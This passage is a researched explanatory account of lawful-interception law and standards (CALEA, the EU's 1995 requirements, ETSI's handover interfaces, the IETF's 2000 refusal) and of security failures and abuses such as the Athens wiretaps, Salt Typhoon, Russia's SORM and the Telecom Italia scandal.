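By the time the fixed-line network was partly ready, people were moving their calls to the internet. CALEA exempted information services, but it also let the FCC treat a company as a carrier if its service had replaced a substantial part of local telephone service and doing so was in the public interest. In 2005 the FCC used this clause to extend the Act to broadband companies that run their own networks and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone system. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in June 2006.

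These companies had until 14 May 2007 to comply, more than twelve years after the Act became law. A Network World columnist wrote that month that it was still unclear who was covered. The companies also had to pay their own compliance costs. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FCC declined to create a national surcharge to recover those costs. The Act still did not cover email.

### Europe's list of requirements

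European governments first agreed on a list of what their police needed and left legislation until later. The list is an annex to the Council of the European Union's *Council Resolution of 17 January 1995 on the lawful interception of telecommunications* (1996), which the member states' ministers adopted. Operators were to give police a target's communications in real time, data about each call, including unanswered calls, and the most accurate location the network had for a mobile phone. In urgent cases they were to start within hours or even minutes. The target was not to notice the interception, and several agencies might intercept the same line without learning about each other.

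The resolution calls for "one or several interfaces" between operators and the police, but leaves the format to each country and makes every requirement subject to national law. It was only a political commitment, so it placed no duty on any operator until a member state acted on it.

The ministers adopted the resolution by written procedure, without a meeting. The campaign group Statewatch complains in *Council Resolution of 17 January 1995 on the lawful interception of telecommunications* that the ministers consulted neither the national parliaments nor the European Parliament, and that the text was not published until November 1996. In the United States, by contrast, before Congress passed CALEA, telephone companies and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, had testified at public hearings.

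Statewatch also attributes the list to the FBI. In Hansard (1997), a British minister described it more vaguely as a set of "international user requirements" and said that all EU members and Norway had signed a memorandum in November 1995 covering the same list. Both texts require operators to separate the target's communications from everyone else's, send them to a monitoring site elsewhere, and remove any encryption the operators themselves applied. These similarities suggest a common origin, though police forces with the same problem might have arrived at similar lists independently.

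European countries were also slow to put the list into practice. The Council of the European Union's *Interception of telecommunications* (April 1996) contains the French delegation's summary of replies from fourteen member states. Only five had implemented the resolution or were doing so, and most expected to reform their telecom laws at least in part. Only two had settled who would pay. In Britain, operators paid for intercepting the signal and the agencies paid to have it sent to them. In Germany, operators paid for the equipment in their networks, while the security services paid for carrying out and recording each interception.

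According to the same summary, British operators welcomed a common list because they expected it to help them negotiate with the manufacturers of their exchanges. A single operator has little influence over a manufacturer that sells worldwide, and a feature built for one customer is expensive. If every European operator needs roughly the same feature, the manufacturer can develop it once and spread the cost.

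### ETSI's three steps

In September 1995 Dutch officials drafted a Council of the European Union letter to inform international standards bodies of the resolution. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), whose members include operators, manufacturers and government bodies, did most of the standards work. It divided the task into three steps: defining what the police needed, what a network had to do to provide it, and exactly how the information should travel.

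The first step was ETSI's *Definition of user requirements for lawful interception of telecommunications* (ETR 331, 1996), which expanded the Council's list and added detailed rules on logging. Operators should record every activation of the interception function, including mistaken and unauthorised ones. The record might show the target, the start and end times, where the material was sent, the employee responsible and the order that permitted the interception. Operators should make these records tamper-proof and let only named staff see them. But each country could decide which of these details to require.

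The second step was ETSI's *Telecommunications security; Lawful Interception (LI); Requirements for network functions* (1998), or ES 201 158. It divided the handover interface into three channels. HI1 carries orders and other administrative messages. HI2 carries data about communications, such as who called whom and when. HI3 carries the content, such as speech.

Separating data from content lets the operator leave the third channel closed when an order permits the police to have only the data. Keeping the administrative channel apart from the network's own controls prevents the police from starting or changing an interception without an authorised employee of the operator. This is very close to the employee rule in CALEA.

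The last step was ETSI's *Handover interface for the lawful interception of telecommunications traffic* (1999), or ES 201 671. It specified the messages down to the coding of individual fields, which was enough detail for a manufacturer to implement them. ETSI had planned from the start to use one general model for all networks, with a specific version for each technology. A new kind of network would need a new version of the interface but could keep the same division into orders, data and content.

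### One court order, from the police to the operator and back

Suppose that in 2000 police in an imaginary European country suspect a man named Pavel of drug trafficking. They apply to a judge, who grants an order naming Pavel, setting start and end dates for the interception, and giving the address to which the operator must send the material. The order also specifies whether the police may have the content of his calls or only data about them.

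The police send the order over HI1 to the office at the telephone company that handles interceptions. In the 1999 standard this "channel" could be a letter or a fax, since ETSI had left a practical electronic system for later study. The company's staff look up Pavel's numbers and find that he has a digital line with three. They assign each number an interception identifier agreed with the police. The staff and the police can then refer to the identifier instead of Pavel's name or number, which limits how many people learn about the investigation. An employee activates the interception in the exchange, and the company confirms this to the police.

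When Pavel makes a call, the exchange sends a "begin" record over HI2, usually within a few seconds. This record shows the numbers involved, the time and the type of service. The exchange sends a "continue" record if he adds a third person to the call, and an "end" record when he hangs up. A fourth type, "report", covers events outside a call, such as switching on call forwarding.

Meanwhile, a copy of the conversation travels over HI3 to the police monitoring centre, using ordinary digital telephone connections. The data and the speech arrive separately, so both carry a call identifier that combines a code for the network with a number for the call. The network code should be unique worldwide. The monitoring centre uses the identifier to match each conversation with its data, even when it receives material from several companies.

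If the connection to the monitoring centre fails, the operator may store the data records and send them later, but the speech is lost. ETSI's 1996 requirements, which represented only the police point of view, had asked operators to hold undelivered material until they could deliver it, but the 1998 standard did not give the network any recording function.

If the customs service has its own order for the same line, the company sets up a second interception with different identifiers and keeps the two strictly apart. When the police order expires, or earlier if the police ask, an employee ends the police interception and the company reports this over HI1. National law, not the standard, determines whether the police must then report back to the judge, tell Pavel about the interception, or destroy the recordings.

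### The internet engineers who refused

The 1999 standard covered telephone calls well but barely covered the internet, because ETSI had left the delivery of most packet data for later study. A telephone call occupied a continuous channel that an exchange could copy, while internet traffic travels in small packets that may take different routes. A 1998 draft resolution, reproduced in Telepolis' *ENFOPOL 98, Rev 1*, would have declared that Europe's 1995 requirements also applied to the internet, but it contained no technical specifications.

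The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open association of engineers from many countries, develops the internet's basic technical standards. In 1999 one of its groups was designing a way for the parts of a distributed telephone exchange to communicate over the internet, and some members asked whether the design should include interception. Since the IETF had never included interception in a standard, its leaders asked all participants whether it should.

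The message that opened the debate, *The IETF's position on technology to support legal intercept*, included the reasonable argument that if somebody had to build interception functions, the IETF might do it more securely than anyone else and could make reliable audits possible. Close to 500 people joined the mailing list, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington. Few spoke strongly in favour of the IETF doing this and many spoke against it, but a sizeable part of the audience abstained in a show of hands.

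In May 2000 the IETF announced in RFC 2804 that it would not consider requirements for wiretapping when writing its standards (IETF, 2000). One reason was that interception laws vary widely between countries, so an international body was the wrong place to design features for them. Another was that police could already intercept much unprotected traffic with existing network tools, and no engineering solution would help them if users encrypted their messages properly.

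The memo's main technical objection was that interception makes a system more complex, and complex systems have more security flaws. Interception also has to work without alerting the people communicating, so the system can never fully guarantee their privacy. The IETF concluded that an interception function lowers a system's security even when nobody is using it. It added that, in its experience, people use effective tools for purposes their designers didn't intend, and someone will eventually exploit a weakness.

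The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping is moral, because its members disagreed. It asked designers to describe interception methods openly, along with their known weaknesses, so that as many people as possible could check them.

ETSI's work weakens the argument about national laws, because its standard handled differences between countries by offering options. The security argument is stronger, and later break-ins into telephone networks have strengthened it further. But internet companies still had legal duties after the IETF's refusal, so others did the engineering. In October 2004 the American equipment maker Cisco published its own interception architecture in the IETF's document series, with a note citing the 2000 memo to explain why such designs were vendor-specific. That year ETSI also began publishing a series of standards for internet traffic, now numbered TS 102 232. One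 part specifies how to deliver intercepted material over internet connections, and others cover services such as email, internet access and internet telephony.

The people who had wanted the IETF to do the work were therefore right that somebody else would if it refused. It is impossible to know whether the IETF would have produced a safer design. Its refusal at least kept interception functions out of the basic protocols that everyone on the internet uses, including people in countries with few limits on surveillance.

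### What became uniform and what stayed national

ETSI's standards made the format and delivery of intercepted material largely uniform, and left most legal questions to each country.

| Matter | What the ETSI standards specify | What each country decides |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Nothing | Which crimes or threats justify interception |
| Authorisation | The operator acts on a lawful order | Whether a judge, a minister or another official issues it |
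| Orders | A separate administrative channel | Whether they arrive on paper or electronically |
| Data about calls | Types of record, coding, identifiers | Which data an agency may receive |
| Content | Live delivery and matching with the data | Whether an agency may receive it |
| Logs | What a record of activations might contain | Which details operators must record |
| Costs | Nothing | How operators and the state share them |

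Even the uniform parts allow some variation. The 1999 standard has a mandatory core and a set of options, and each country selects the options that suit its law. A manufacturer can build all the options into one product and enable different ones in different countries. Cisco likewise designed a small set of common interfaces while accepting that delivery formats might differ by country.

The United States kept its own family of standards, beginning with J-STD-025. But the FBI also took part in the work of ETSI and the Third Generation Partnership Project, which writes mobile network standards, because many equipment manufacturers were based outside the United States.

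The rules on how long operators must keep records of past calls show how hard it is to make the legal side uniform. In 2006 the EU passed a directive requiring operators to keep records of calls and internet connections for between six months and two years. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in 2014 as too great an intrusion into privacy, and national law again sets retention periods. The handover standards described so far apply only from the moment an interception begins, but ETSI also has a standard for requesting and delivering stored records, TS 102 657. An operator can use the same format whether its country requires it to keep records for six months or for two years.

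A shared format also gave no agency the right to approach an operator abroad. ETSI's 1996 requirements included a draft section on services that one country's residents receive from equipment in another. It proposed that each foreign operator should have a legal entity in the residents' country, on which the police could serve an order. ETSI's 1999 handover standard allowed cross-border orders only under international laws or agreements. One such agreement, an EU convention of May 2000, allows a member state to ask another to intercept a person's communications and pass them on directly. The convention came into force in 2005.

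## What security holes have interception interfaces created?

In 2000, the IETF refused to design for wiretapping and warned that an interception function makes a network less secure even when nobody is using it. In the best-documented example, which began in Greece in 2004, intruders took over the interception function of a mobile network whose operator had not yet bought the software needed to use it lawfully.

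### The Athens wiretaps of 2004–2005

Vodafone Greece, then the country's largest mobile operator, used telephone exchanges made by the Swedish company Ericsson. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the events from hundreds of pages of testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee.

Ericsson's interception product had two parts. One ran inside the exchange and copied calls. The other was a management program in which the operator's staff entered each court order, and it kept the list of authorised wiretaps. An auditor could find taps without an order by comparing that list with the taps running in the exchange. In early 2003 a routine upgrade put the copying part into Vodafone's exchanges. Vodafone had not bought the management program, so its exchanges could tap telephones, but it had no list to check the taps against.

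In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics opened, somebody secretly installed software in three of the exchanges. Whenever a targeted phone made or received a call, the exchange sent a copy of the conversation to one of several prepaid mobile phones. The targets were about a hundred people, including the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, naval staff, peace activists and an employee of the American embassy. Nobody has found any recordings, and it is still unclear how many calls the intruders listened to.

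The intruders gave themselves away by accident on 24 January 2005, when an update to their software stopped some text messages from getting through. The exchange automatically reported the failure, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to look into what seemed a harmless fault. Ericsson's engineers searched the exchange's routine backups and found lists of the tapped numbers, and then the hidden program itself. They told Vodafone on 4 March. On 8 March the chief executive of Vodafone Greece ordered his technicians to remove the program, and on 10 March he informed the government. A decree setting out Greek procedures for lawful interception took effect that same day, when the copying function had already been in the network for about two years.

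The removal hurt the investigation badly. While the prepaid phones were still in use, police might have located them and caught whoever was listening. Prevelakis and Spinellis think that shutting down the program almost certainly warned the intruders. (Their own timeline shows no calls from those phones after 4 March, the day Ericsson reported its discovery, so the intruders may have learned of it even earlier.)

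Much of the other evidence was lost too. The exchanges kept their activity logs for only five days because the logs shared storage space with billing data. In July 2005 Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers that controlled access to the exchanges' management system. The upgrade erased the access logs, and Vodafone had kept no backups. It also destroyed the visitors' book of one exchange building when the normal six-month retention period ended. The police interviewed employees but did not seize the equipment, apparently because they feared disrupting the network. In December 2006 the Greek communications-privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million.

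The investigators never established whether the intruders had help from inside Vodafone. Writing the program took rare knowledge of Ericsson's exchanges, but many people in Athens had it because a local company had developed software for Ericsson for years. Costas Tsalikidis, Vodafone's head of network planning, died on 9 March 2005, the day after the order to remove the program. His death looked like suicide, but his family never accepted that, and in 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had not investigated the death adequately. Greek investigators connected some of the prepaid phones with the American embassy, and in 2015 the authorities issued an arrest warrant for an American intelligence officer, but nobody has publicly proved who ordered the taps.

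Buying the missing management program might not have been enough to detect the intrusion, because the intruders kept their list of numbers where the exchange's normal functions would not show it. An auditor could have compared the two official lists and found nothing wrong. An error report and a set of backups, which the exchange produced for maintenance, exposed the intruders. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin's *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007) therefore urged everyone who designs or runs such systems, not only security staff, to take logging seriously. According to Spinellis's *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, both Bellovin's article and Blaze's *Debugging the Greek cellphone scandal* (2007) concluded that interception functions built into a network invite abuse.

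### Salt Typhoon: what officials have confirmed

In September 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that hackers had broken into several American internet and telephone companies. Officials attribute the intrusions to a Chinese state-backed group they call Salt Typhoon. The victims included Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The FCC counts at least eight companies, while Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, counts at least nine. The hackers targeted the phones of politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate.

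Many accounts state without qualification that the hackers broke into the wiretap systems that CALEA requires. The public evidence for this includes a joint statement that the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued on 13 November 2024. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* reported further details that autumn, mostly from unnamed sources.

| Claim about the hackers | Source | Standing |
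|---|---|---|
| They stole customers' call records | FBI and CISA | Confirmed |
| They obtained private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics | FBI and CISA | Confirmed |
| They copied some information that was subject to court-ordered law-enforcement requests | FBI and CISA | Confirmed |
| They had access, perhaps for months, to infrastructure that carriers use to answer wiretap requests | *Wall Street Journal* | Press report, which the FCC later cited |
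| They obtained a nearly complete list of the numbers the Justice Department was monitoring | *New York Times* | Press report |
| They used the carriers' own interception functions to listen to calls | None | Not publicly established |

The confirmed claim about law-enforcement requests is close to the *Journal*'s report but does not quite match it. A carrier may store information about court orders in its interception system, its legal department's files, or an ordinary database, and the joint statement did not specify where the hackers found it. The privacy group EPIC (the Electronic Privacy Information Center) went further than the officials in *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025), which treated access to federal wiretap requests as an established fact.

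If the *Times* report is right, the list may have been more useful to China than any single conversation. American counterintelligence taps the phones of suspected spies, so a foreign agency with the list could tell which of its agents the Americans had discovered and which were still safe.

More is public about how the hackers got in. According to the FCC, they exploited known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and did not need any previously unknown flaw. A former official told Gallagher that they also used SS7, an old protocol that telephone networks use to exchange information about calls, for some early reconnaissance but not to gain entry. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a House investigation of three Chinese state-owned carriers that had kept equipment and network connections in the United States. One of their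 networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. That is worth investigating but proves little alone, because internet traffic passes through many networks whose owners don't know what it contains.

In December 2024, while the hackers were still in some of the networks, American officials advised the public to use encrypted messaging. End-to-end encryption protects a conversation even if an intruder controls the carrier's entire network, but it doesn't hide the carrier's call records.

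### A duty to secure networks, and its reversal

The FCC first responded by interpreting the existing wiretap law, CALEA, as imposing a security duty. It adopted *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (January 2025) five days before the change of administration. The ruling relied on CALEA's rule that any interception in a carrier's "switching premises" needs lawful authorisation and an employee's action. The FCC reasoned that if carriers must ensure that only such interceptions happen, they must also keep everybody else out, including foreign hackers. It added that Congress had considered and dropped narrower wording limited to lawfully authorised interceptions.

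The FCC thought carriers were unlikely to meet this duty without basic precautions: limiting each employee's access to what the job requires, changing default passwords, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and fixing known flaws. These precautions had to cover the whole company, because an intruder who gets in through an office computer or a supplier can move through the network to the surveillance systems. The duty applied immediately. A separate FCC proposal would have required a much wider group of companies, from broadcasters to satellite operators, to certify each year that they had a cybersecurity plan and were following it.

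Three industry associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling. Under a new chairman who had dissented in January, it did so by two votes to one, in an order with the same title (November 2025). The new majority argued that only courts can enforce CALEA directly, and that the FCC can enforce only its own rules under the Act and had made none on this point. It also objected that "switching premises" does not mean a carrier's entire network. Courts have mostly understood "interception" as capturing a message in transit, whereas passwords and access limits also protect stored data. The majority considered the duty too vague to be useful and unsuited to small carriers.

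The order relied instead on carriers' voluntary promises, such as fixing flaws faster, reviewing who has access and sharing more information about threats. Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, arguing that "handshake agreements without teeth" would not stop hackers working for a foreign state, and that there would be no standard for judging the carriers after the next breach.

The November majority has the better reading of the statute, because "switching premises" is hard to stretch to cover passwords in a billing department. But the January ruling describes real break-ins better, and the November order does not address its point that intruders reach the exchange from somewhere else. The order also contradicts itself. It attributes Salt Typhoon to hackers who exploited known and avoidable weaknesses, yet it finds that a duty to fix known weaknesses did not respond to the threat. It also faults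 the FCC for acting without making rules, while withdrawing the proposal to make them.

In September 2026 two senators introduced the *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act* (2026), which would make the voluntary approach more formal. The sponsors are Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*), which gives the bill a better chance of passing than most. It would set up a working group of officials and companies in the Commerce Department to write best practices for carriers and their suppliers, and to create a network of independent assessors who could certify that a company follows them. Certification would be optional (The Record, *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt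 Typhoon hacks*), so a carrier that did nothing would break no law. Certification could still have some effect if large customers or insurers began to ask for it.

Two months later, Gallagher reported on a study that CISA had commissioned and then withheld for four years. The study had concluded in June 2022 that American telephone networks had "major structural vulnerabilities", including SS7, and that attackers anywhere in the world could readily compromise them. Senator Ron Wyden, who had pressed for its release, argues that publication in 2022 would have given Congress time to impose mandatory standards and prevent the intrusions. That seems optimistic, because Congress has still not passed such standards two years after Salt Typhoon became public. The hackers also did not get in through SS7. Still, by keeping the study secret, CISA denied carriers' customers and most legislators a warning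 that might have changed what they demanded.

### The case against built-in access

Security researchers had made a general argument against built-in access long before Salt Typhoon. Its best-known version is *Keys Under Doormats*, a 2015 report by fifteen cryptographers and computer scientists, including Bellovin and Blaze. It responded to American and British officials who wanted guaranteed access to encrypted messages and devices. Encryption raises some problems of its own, but much of the argument applies to any channel that gives outsiders access to protected data.

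Part of the explanation is the complexity the IETF described, but interception features are also unusually hard to test because they have to work in secret. In Athens, the clearest case, an upgrade added an interception function that the operator had no use for yet, and the intruders built their program around it. Susan Landau, who also co-wrote the 2015 report, has written that when the US National Security Agency tested exchanges built to comply with CALEA, it found security problems in every one. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since exchanges without interception functions might have had security problems too.

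Built-in access also concentrates valuable information in one place. An intruder who wants to know whom the police are watching normally has to break into police systems, but once operators receive and carry out surveillance orders, the intruder can break into an operator's systems instead. Salt Typhoon fits this argument, at least as far as the copied court-order information goes. So does an earlier break-in at Google. In 2013 the *Washington Post* reported, citing current and former officials, that Chinese hackers who entered Google's systems a few years before had gained access to a database of American surveillance orders. Google is not a telephone company and had no CALEA wiretap equipment for its email, but it kept records of the orders it received, as any company that regularly answers official requests has to do.

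Another objection to standards is that if every operator uses the same interface, one design flaw exposes all of them. In 2010 Tom Cross, a researcher at IBM, studied Cisco's published interception architecture and found weaknesses that might have allowed unauthorised people to start an interception. Cisco's equipment is used worldwide, so many networks could have been affected, but there is no public record of anyone exploiting the weaknesses on a large scale. In the Athens case, Ericsson checked its exchanges in other countries and found no other copy of the hidden program. A shared flaw is a real danger in principle, but no known break-in to interception functions has yet used one flaw to open many operators' systems at once.

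### Can a common standard be safer?

Supporters of standards draw the opposite lesson from Cross's work. He could find the weaknesses because Cisco had published its design, and Cisco could then correct them for everyone. Without a common interface, each operator usually has its own, which its engineers may design in a hurry and outsiders never examine. Those who wanted the IETF to take on the work made the same argument.

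Suppose that thirty operators each have an interface with a 10% chance of a serious break-in in any year. If the designs are unrelated, about three operators will suffer one in an average year, and only about 4% of years will have none. Now suppose that all thirty share a design in which any exploitable flaw opens every system, again with a 10% chance a year. About nine years in ten will have no break-ins, and in the tenth all thirty operators will suffer one together. The average is still three a year. A common standard therefore replaces frequent small failures with rare, very large ones, and it lowers the average only if expert review pushes the yearly chance below 10%.

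A large failure may also do more than thirty times the damage of a small one, because an intruder with every operator's list of targets sees nearly all of an investigation rather than the part revealed by one operator's list. Operators can reduce this risk by sharing the message format but not the software that handles the messages, so that a flaw in one manufacturer's program affects only that manufacturer's customers. The ETSI standards permit this, although in practice a few large manufacturers supply most operators.

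A manufacturer can correct a shared flaw once, but every operator has to install the correction. Years after the FBI had paid for interception software under CALEA, most of the old fixed-line exchanges it covered were still not using it. SS7 is not an interception interface, but it is an even better test of whether shared flaws get fixed, because it is a worldwide standard whose weaknesses experts have discussed openly for years. Operators have added filters and other defences, but they can't replace the protocol while networks elsewhere still depend on it, and the 2022 study still listed it among the country's vulnerabilities. This shows that open review does little good when thousands of companies have to act on the results.

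The other reply to the researchers is that most intruders don't need an interception interface. Salt Typhoon's hackers got in through neglected equipment and flaws that often had fixes available. Removing CALEA's requirements would not have kept them out, and they would still have found call records, which carriers keep for billing. On this view, spending money on basic security does more good than arguing about wiretap design.

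This reply is convincing about how intruders enter a network but not about what they can do once inside. In Athens, they could make an exchange copy a minister's calls because Ericsson had already built a call-copying function. In the United States, an intruder who came through a badly maintained router could look for court-order information because the law requires carriers to act on court orders. Without interception duties, neither network would have been secure, but intruders would have gained less from breaking in. How much an operator has gathered inside its network matters more when ordinary break-ins are easy.

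## How have authorised users abused such interfaces, and what has restrained them?

Officials and operators' own staff can abuse an interception system without breaking into it, because they already have access. Such abuse is harder to document than a break-in, because an unlawful tap looks much like a lawful one from inside the network and secrecy laws often forbid people who notice something from talking about it.

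### Russia's direct access

Under both European standards and American law, an employee of the operator starts each interception. In Russia, the security service, the FSB, can start one without the operator, through a system known by its Russian initials, SORM. The European Court of Human Rights' *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) describes the system in detail, using the government orders that set its technical requirements.

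Each mobile operator had to install interception equipment and connect it to a terminal at the agency. An officer at the terminal entered a target, and copying had to start within thirty seconds. The officer could choose to receive everything, including conversations, or only data such as the numbers called and the phone's location. The operator's employees were not allowed to see who the targets were, and the rules prohibited the equipment from logging any information about targets or about what it had sent to the terminal. Operators also had to store customers' names, passport numbers, connections and payments for three years, in databases that the agencies could search remotely at any time.

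Russian law required a court order for interception, except for the first 48 hours in urgent cases, but officers generally didn't have to show the order to the operator. In 2000 Russia's Supreme Court struck down a rule that operators need not be told about interceptions or given the orders. The communications ministry repealed the rule, but said in 2006 that the repeal did not oblige anyone to inform operators. In 2008 Moscow's city council discussed a proposal to make agencies show a court order when they asked for subscriber information. Officials replied that the orders were classified, and the proposal failed.

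### The Zakharov case

Roman Zakharov edited an aviation magazine and chaired the St Petersburg branch of a press-freedom group. In 2003 he sued three mobile operators and asked a Russian court to have the SORM equipment removed. His best evidence was a pair of court orders that authorised interceptions after the fact, including one from October 2002 that covered calls made in 2001. The Russian courts refused to consider these orders because they concerned other people, and dismissed his claim because he had not shown that his own calls were intercepted.

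That reasoning would defeat almost any claim, because Russia never told people that it had tapped them. The European Court therefore let Zakharov challenge the law itself. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Secret surveillance in Russia violates the right to privacy* explains that the mere existence of secret surveillance can be enough for a claim under certain conditions. In December 2015 the court held unanimously that the Russian system violated the right to private life.

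The judges did not object to interception as such, and they approved of several Russian rules, including those on who could see intercepted material. Their main concern was the combination of direct access and the ban on logs. If an officer tapped a line without a court order, the operator would not notice, because it was never shown court orders, and an inspector would find no record of the tap. No form of supervision could therefore detect unlawful interceptions. The judges called such a system "particularly prone to abuse".

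The judgment is weaker evidence of how often abuse happened. Zakharov submitted news reports about senior police officers suspected of tapping politicians and businessmen in return for bribes from their rivals. Witnesses in those reports described the practice as widespread and said anyone could buy a transcript. The judges recorded these reports but did not rule on whether they were true.

The ruling did little to restrain Russia. In 2016 Russia passed a law requiring operators to store the contents of calls and messages for up to six months, and in September 2022 it ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. The ruling's standards still apply to the 46 countries that remain parties.

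### Direct access elsewhere

Other countries besides Russia had such a system. Vodafone's *Law Enforcement Disclosure report* (2014) covered 29 countries, and in most of them the company controlled the interception equipment in its own network. In a "small number", the law gave agencies their own permanent link to the network, so Vodafone never received a demand for interception.

Vodafone did not name these countries, as Alliance News pointed out at the time. The digital-rights group Access Now found hints in the company's summary of national laws that direct access was possible in Albania, Qatar, Britain, Ireland and Hungary. The laws might have permitted a direct link, but Access Now's findings do not show that the agencies had installed one. Three of the five countries were EU members at the time, so weak legal limits on access were not confined to authoritarian states.

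Vodafone prefers to follow the ETSI standards wherever the law allows, because the handover interface keeps the agency's monitoring centre separate from the rest of the network. A standard interface can therefore protect customers as well as expose them, but a government can still pass a law to bypass it.

The Global Network Initiative's *Defining Direct Access* (2021) warns that these arrangements usually extract data in bulk, while ordinary requests tend to concern particular people. The initiative, whose members include companies and human-rights groups, objects most to removing the company as a check, because a company that doesn't know about an interception can't question it, count it or tell the customer. Telenor's *Annual Authority Request Disclosure Report 2025* (2025) says some countries still oblige the Norwegian operator to allow permanent access over which it has "no control or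 visibility".

### The same equipment in Iran

In 2008 Nokia Siemens Networks, a Finnish-German company, supplied a monitoring centre to Iran's state telephone company. The sale became a scandal in June 2009, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported on it during the protests over Iran's disputed presidential election. The company replied that it had provided only the standard ability to intercept local voice calls, which many Western governments require in their own networks, and no equipment for filtering or inspecting internet traffic. A year later one of its executives acknowledged to the European Parliament that there were credible reports that Iran had used telephone monitoring to suppress dissent.

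If the company's account is right, its product worked in Iran as it was designed to work in Europe. The limits on interception come from national law, not from ETSI's standards, so they no longer apply once a manufacturer exports the equipment to another country.

The EU banned the export of such monitoring equipment to Iran in March 2012, more than three years after the sale. The Global Network Initiative wants stronger export controls for countries with repressive records, and suggests that sellers write respect for due process into their licences. Export controls can slow a government down, but European controls don't stop it from buying elsewhere. Telenor cites recent reports that Chinese surveillance technology is on sale abroad and may be used in Pakistan, where Telenor ran a network until 2025.

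### Insiders at Telecom Italia

In late November 2005 an Italian woman received an anonymous envelope containing 24 pages of her husband's mobile-phone records. The records listed his incoming and outgoing calls for September and October, and some of his locations. He complained to the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority.

Telecom Italia replied that it had found no sign of anybody viewing or extracting his records in those months, but admitted it could not rule out access by its own IT staff. Its systems recorded when these administrators logged in, but not what they did afterwards. The Garante's *Need for Enhanced Security Measures in Processing Telephone Traffic Data* (2006) gave the company 120 days to start logging every operation on call records, including viewing them, in a form nobody could alter. It also barred the staff who ran the databases from granting access rights.

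The news site Blitz Quotidiano describes what may be the same leak. In 2006 a prosecutor in Rome looked into a separation case in which the wife had used her husband's call records as proof of infidelity. Someone had obtained the records through a flaw in Radar, an application at Telecom Italia's mobile division.

By then prosecutors in Milan were investigating a much larger case. EDRi's *Telecom Italia wiretapping scandal* (2006) reported that the suspects included a senior military-intelligence officer, a private investigator and Giuliano Tavaroli, Telecom Italia's former head of security. The investigator's computers held a huge archive of files on magistrates, politicians, footballers and referees. Tavaroli's old post handled every wiretap request from the courts, and the company's inquiry found that somebody could have used its wiretapping equipment without leaving a trace.

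In September 2006 police arrested 20 people, including Tavaroli, according to The Independent. Telecom Italia's former chairman replied that the company and its main shareholder, Pirelli, were "the wounded parties", Fierce Network reported. The best-documented abuse concerns call records, which operators keep with or without an interception interface, although newspapers called it a wiretapping scandal.

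### How well the safeguards worked

The Russian and Italian cases test the same six safeguards under very different governments.

| Safeguard | Russia's SORM | Telecom Italia's call records |
|---|---|---|
| Court approval beforehand | Required, but officers could tap without it | Irrelevant to insiders who never applied |
| Activation by the operator | None | The suspects included the operator's own staff |
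| Tamper-evident logs | Forbidden | Missing for IT administrators |
| Independent audit | Prosecutors, who also approved many requests | A regulator, but only after a complaint |
| Notice to those affected | Never | One victim found out from an anonymous letter |
| Public statistics | Court approvals, but not actual taps | Would not have counted a secret leak |

Court approval can be a weaker restraint than it appears. In 2013 Russian courts granted 594,194 of 609,983 requests, or 97%. That rate doesn't by itself prove that judges were careless, since agencies may have brought only their better cases. But according to notes from three district courts, one never refused a request, and none ever asked an agency for further evidence. Russian law also kept material about informers and undercover agents from judges, so they often could not have checked the suspicion even if they had tried. The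 European Court of Human Rights concluded that the courts did not verify whether there was a reasonable suspicion.

When the operator activates surveillance, a second organisation stands between the agency and the customer. Deutsche Telekom's *Transparency matters greatly to us* reports that its staff in Germany activated nearly 36,000 surveillance measures in 2024 and that its experts review each request for legal compliance. Vodafone also rejects defective demands, but its staff know nothing about the investigation behind an order, so they usually can't judge whether it is justified. They can still confirm that an order exists, which Russian operators could not do.

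Even this limited check depends on how many requests arrive and how free the company is to refuse. In Bangladesh, Telenor received 3,697,888 requests for historical data in 2025, about one for every 23 subscribers, and met 99.998% of them. Nobody can examine that many requests closely. A company that refuses may also lose its licence, and its employees may go to prison.

Logs matter most when the operator's own staff are the suspects. The Garante, considering a private company, and the European Court, considering a security service, reached much the same conclusion about logs within ten years of each other. Without a complete record, an inspector can examine only the activity that people chose to declare. The log also has to be kept long enough to inspect, and outside the control of the people it describes. Vodafone Greece's exchanges kept activity logs for only five days.

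Somebody independent then has to read them. Russian prosecutors approved interception requests in criminal investigations and also inspected how agencies carried them out. They could inspect the FSB's counterintelligence work only if an individual complained. Complaints were unlikely because individuals never learned of the work. In 2007 the Prosecutor General's office had to ask a campaign group for copies of SORM's technical annexes because it had failed to get them from the ministry. Italy's regulator was independent and ordered a sensible remedy, but it acted on this leak only because somebody had posted the evidence to the victim's wife.

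Notifying people that they were under surveillance gives them a chance to complain. Notice can't be given during an investigation, and the European Court accepts that it may have to be delayed for years. In Germany, an independent commission decides when to inform the person. Britain doesn't require notice, but anyone who suspects interception can apply to a special tribunal without first proving that it happened. The Court has accepted both arrangements. Britain's is easier for the agencies, but it helps only people who already suspect something.

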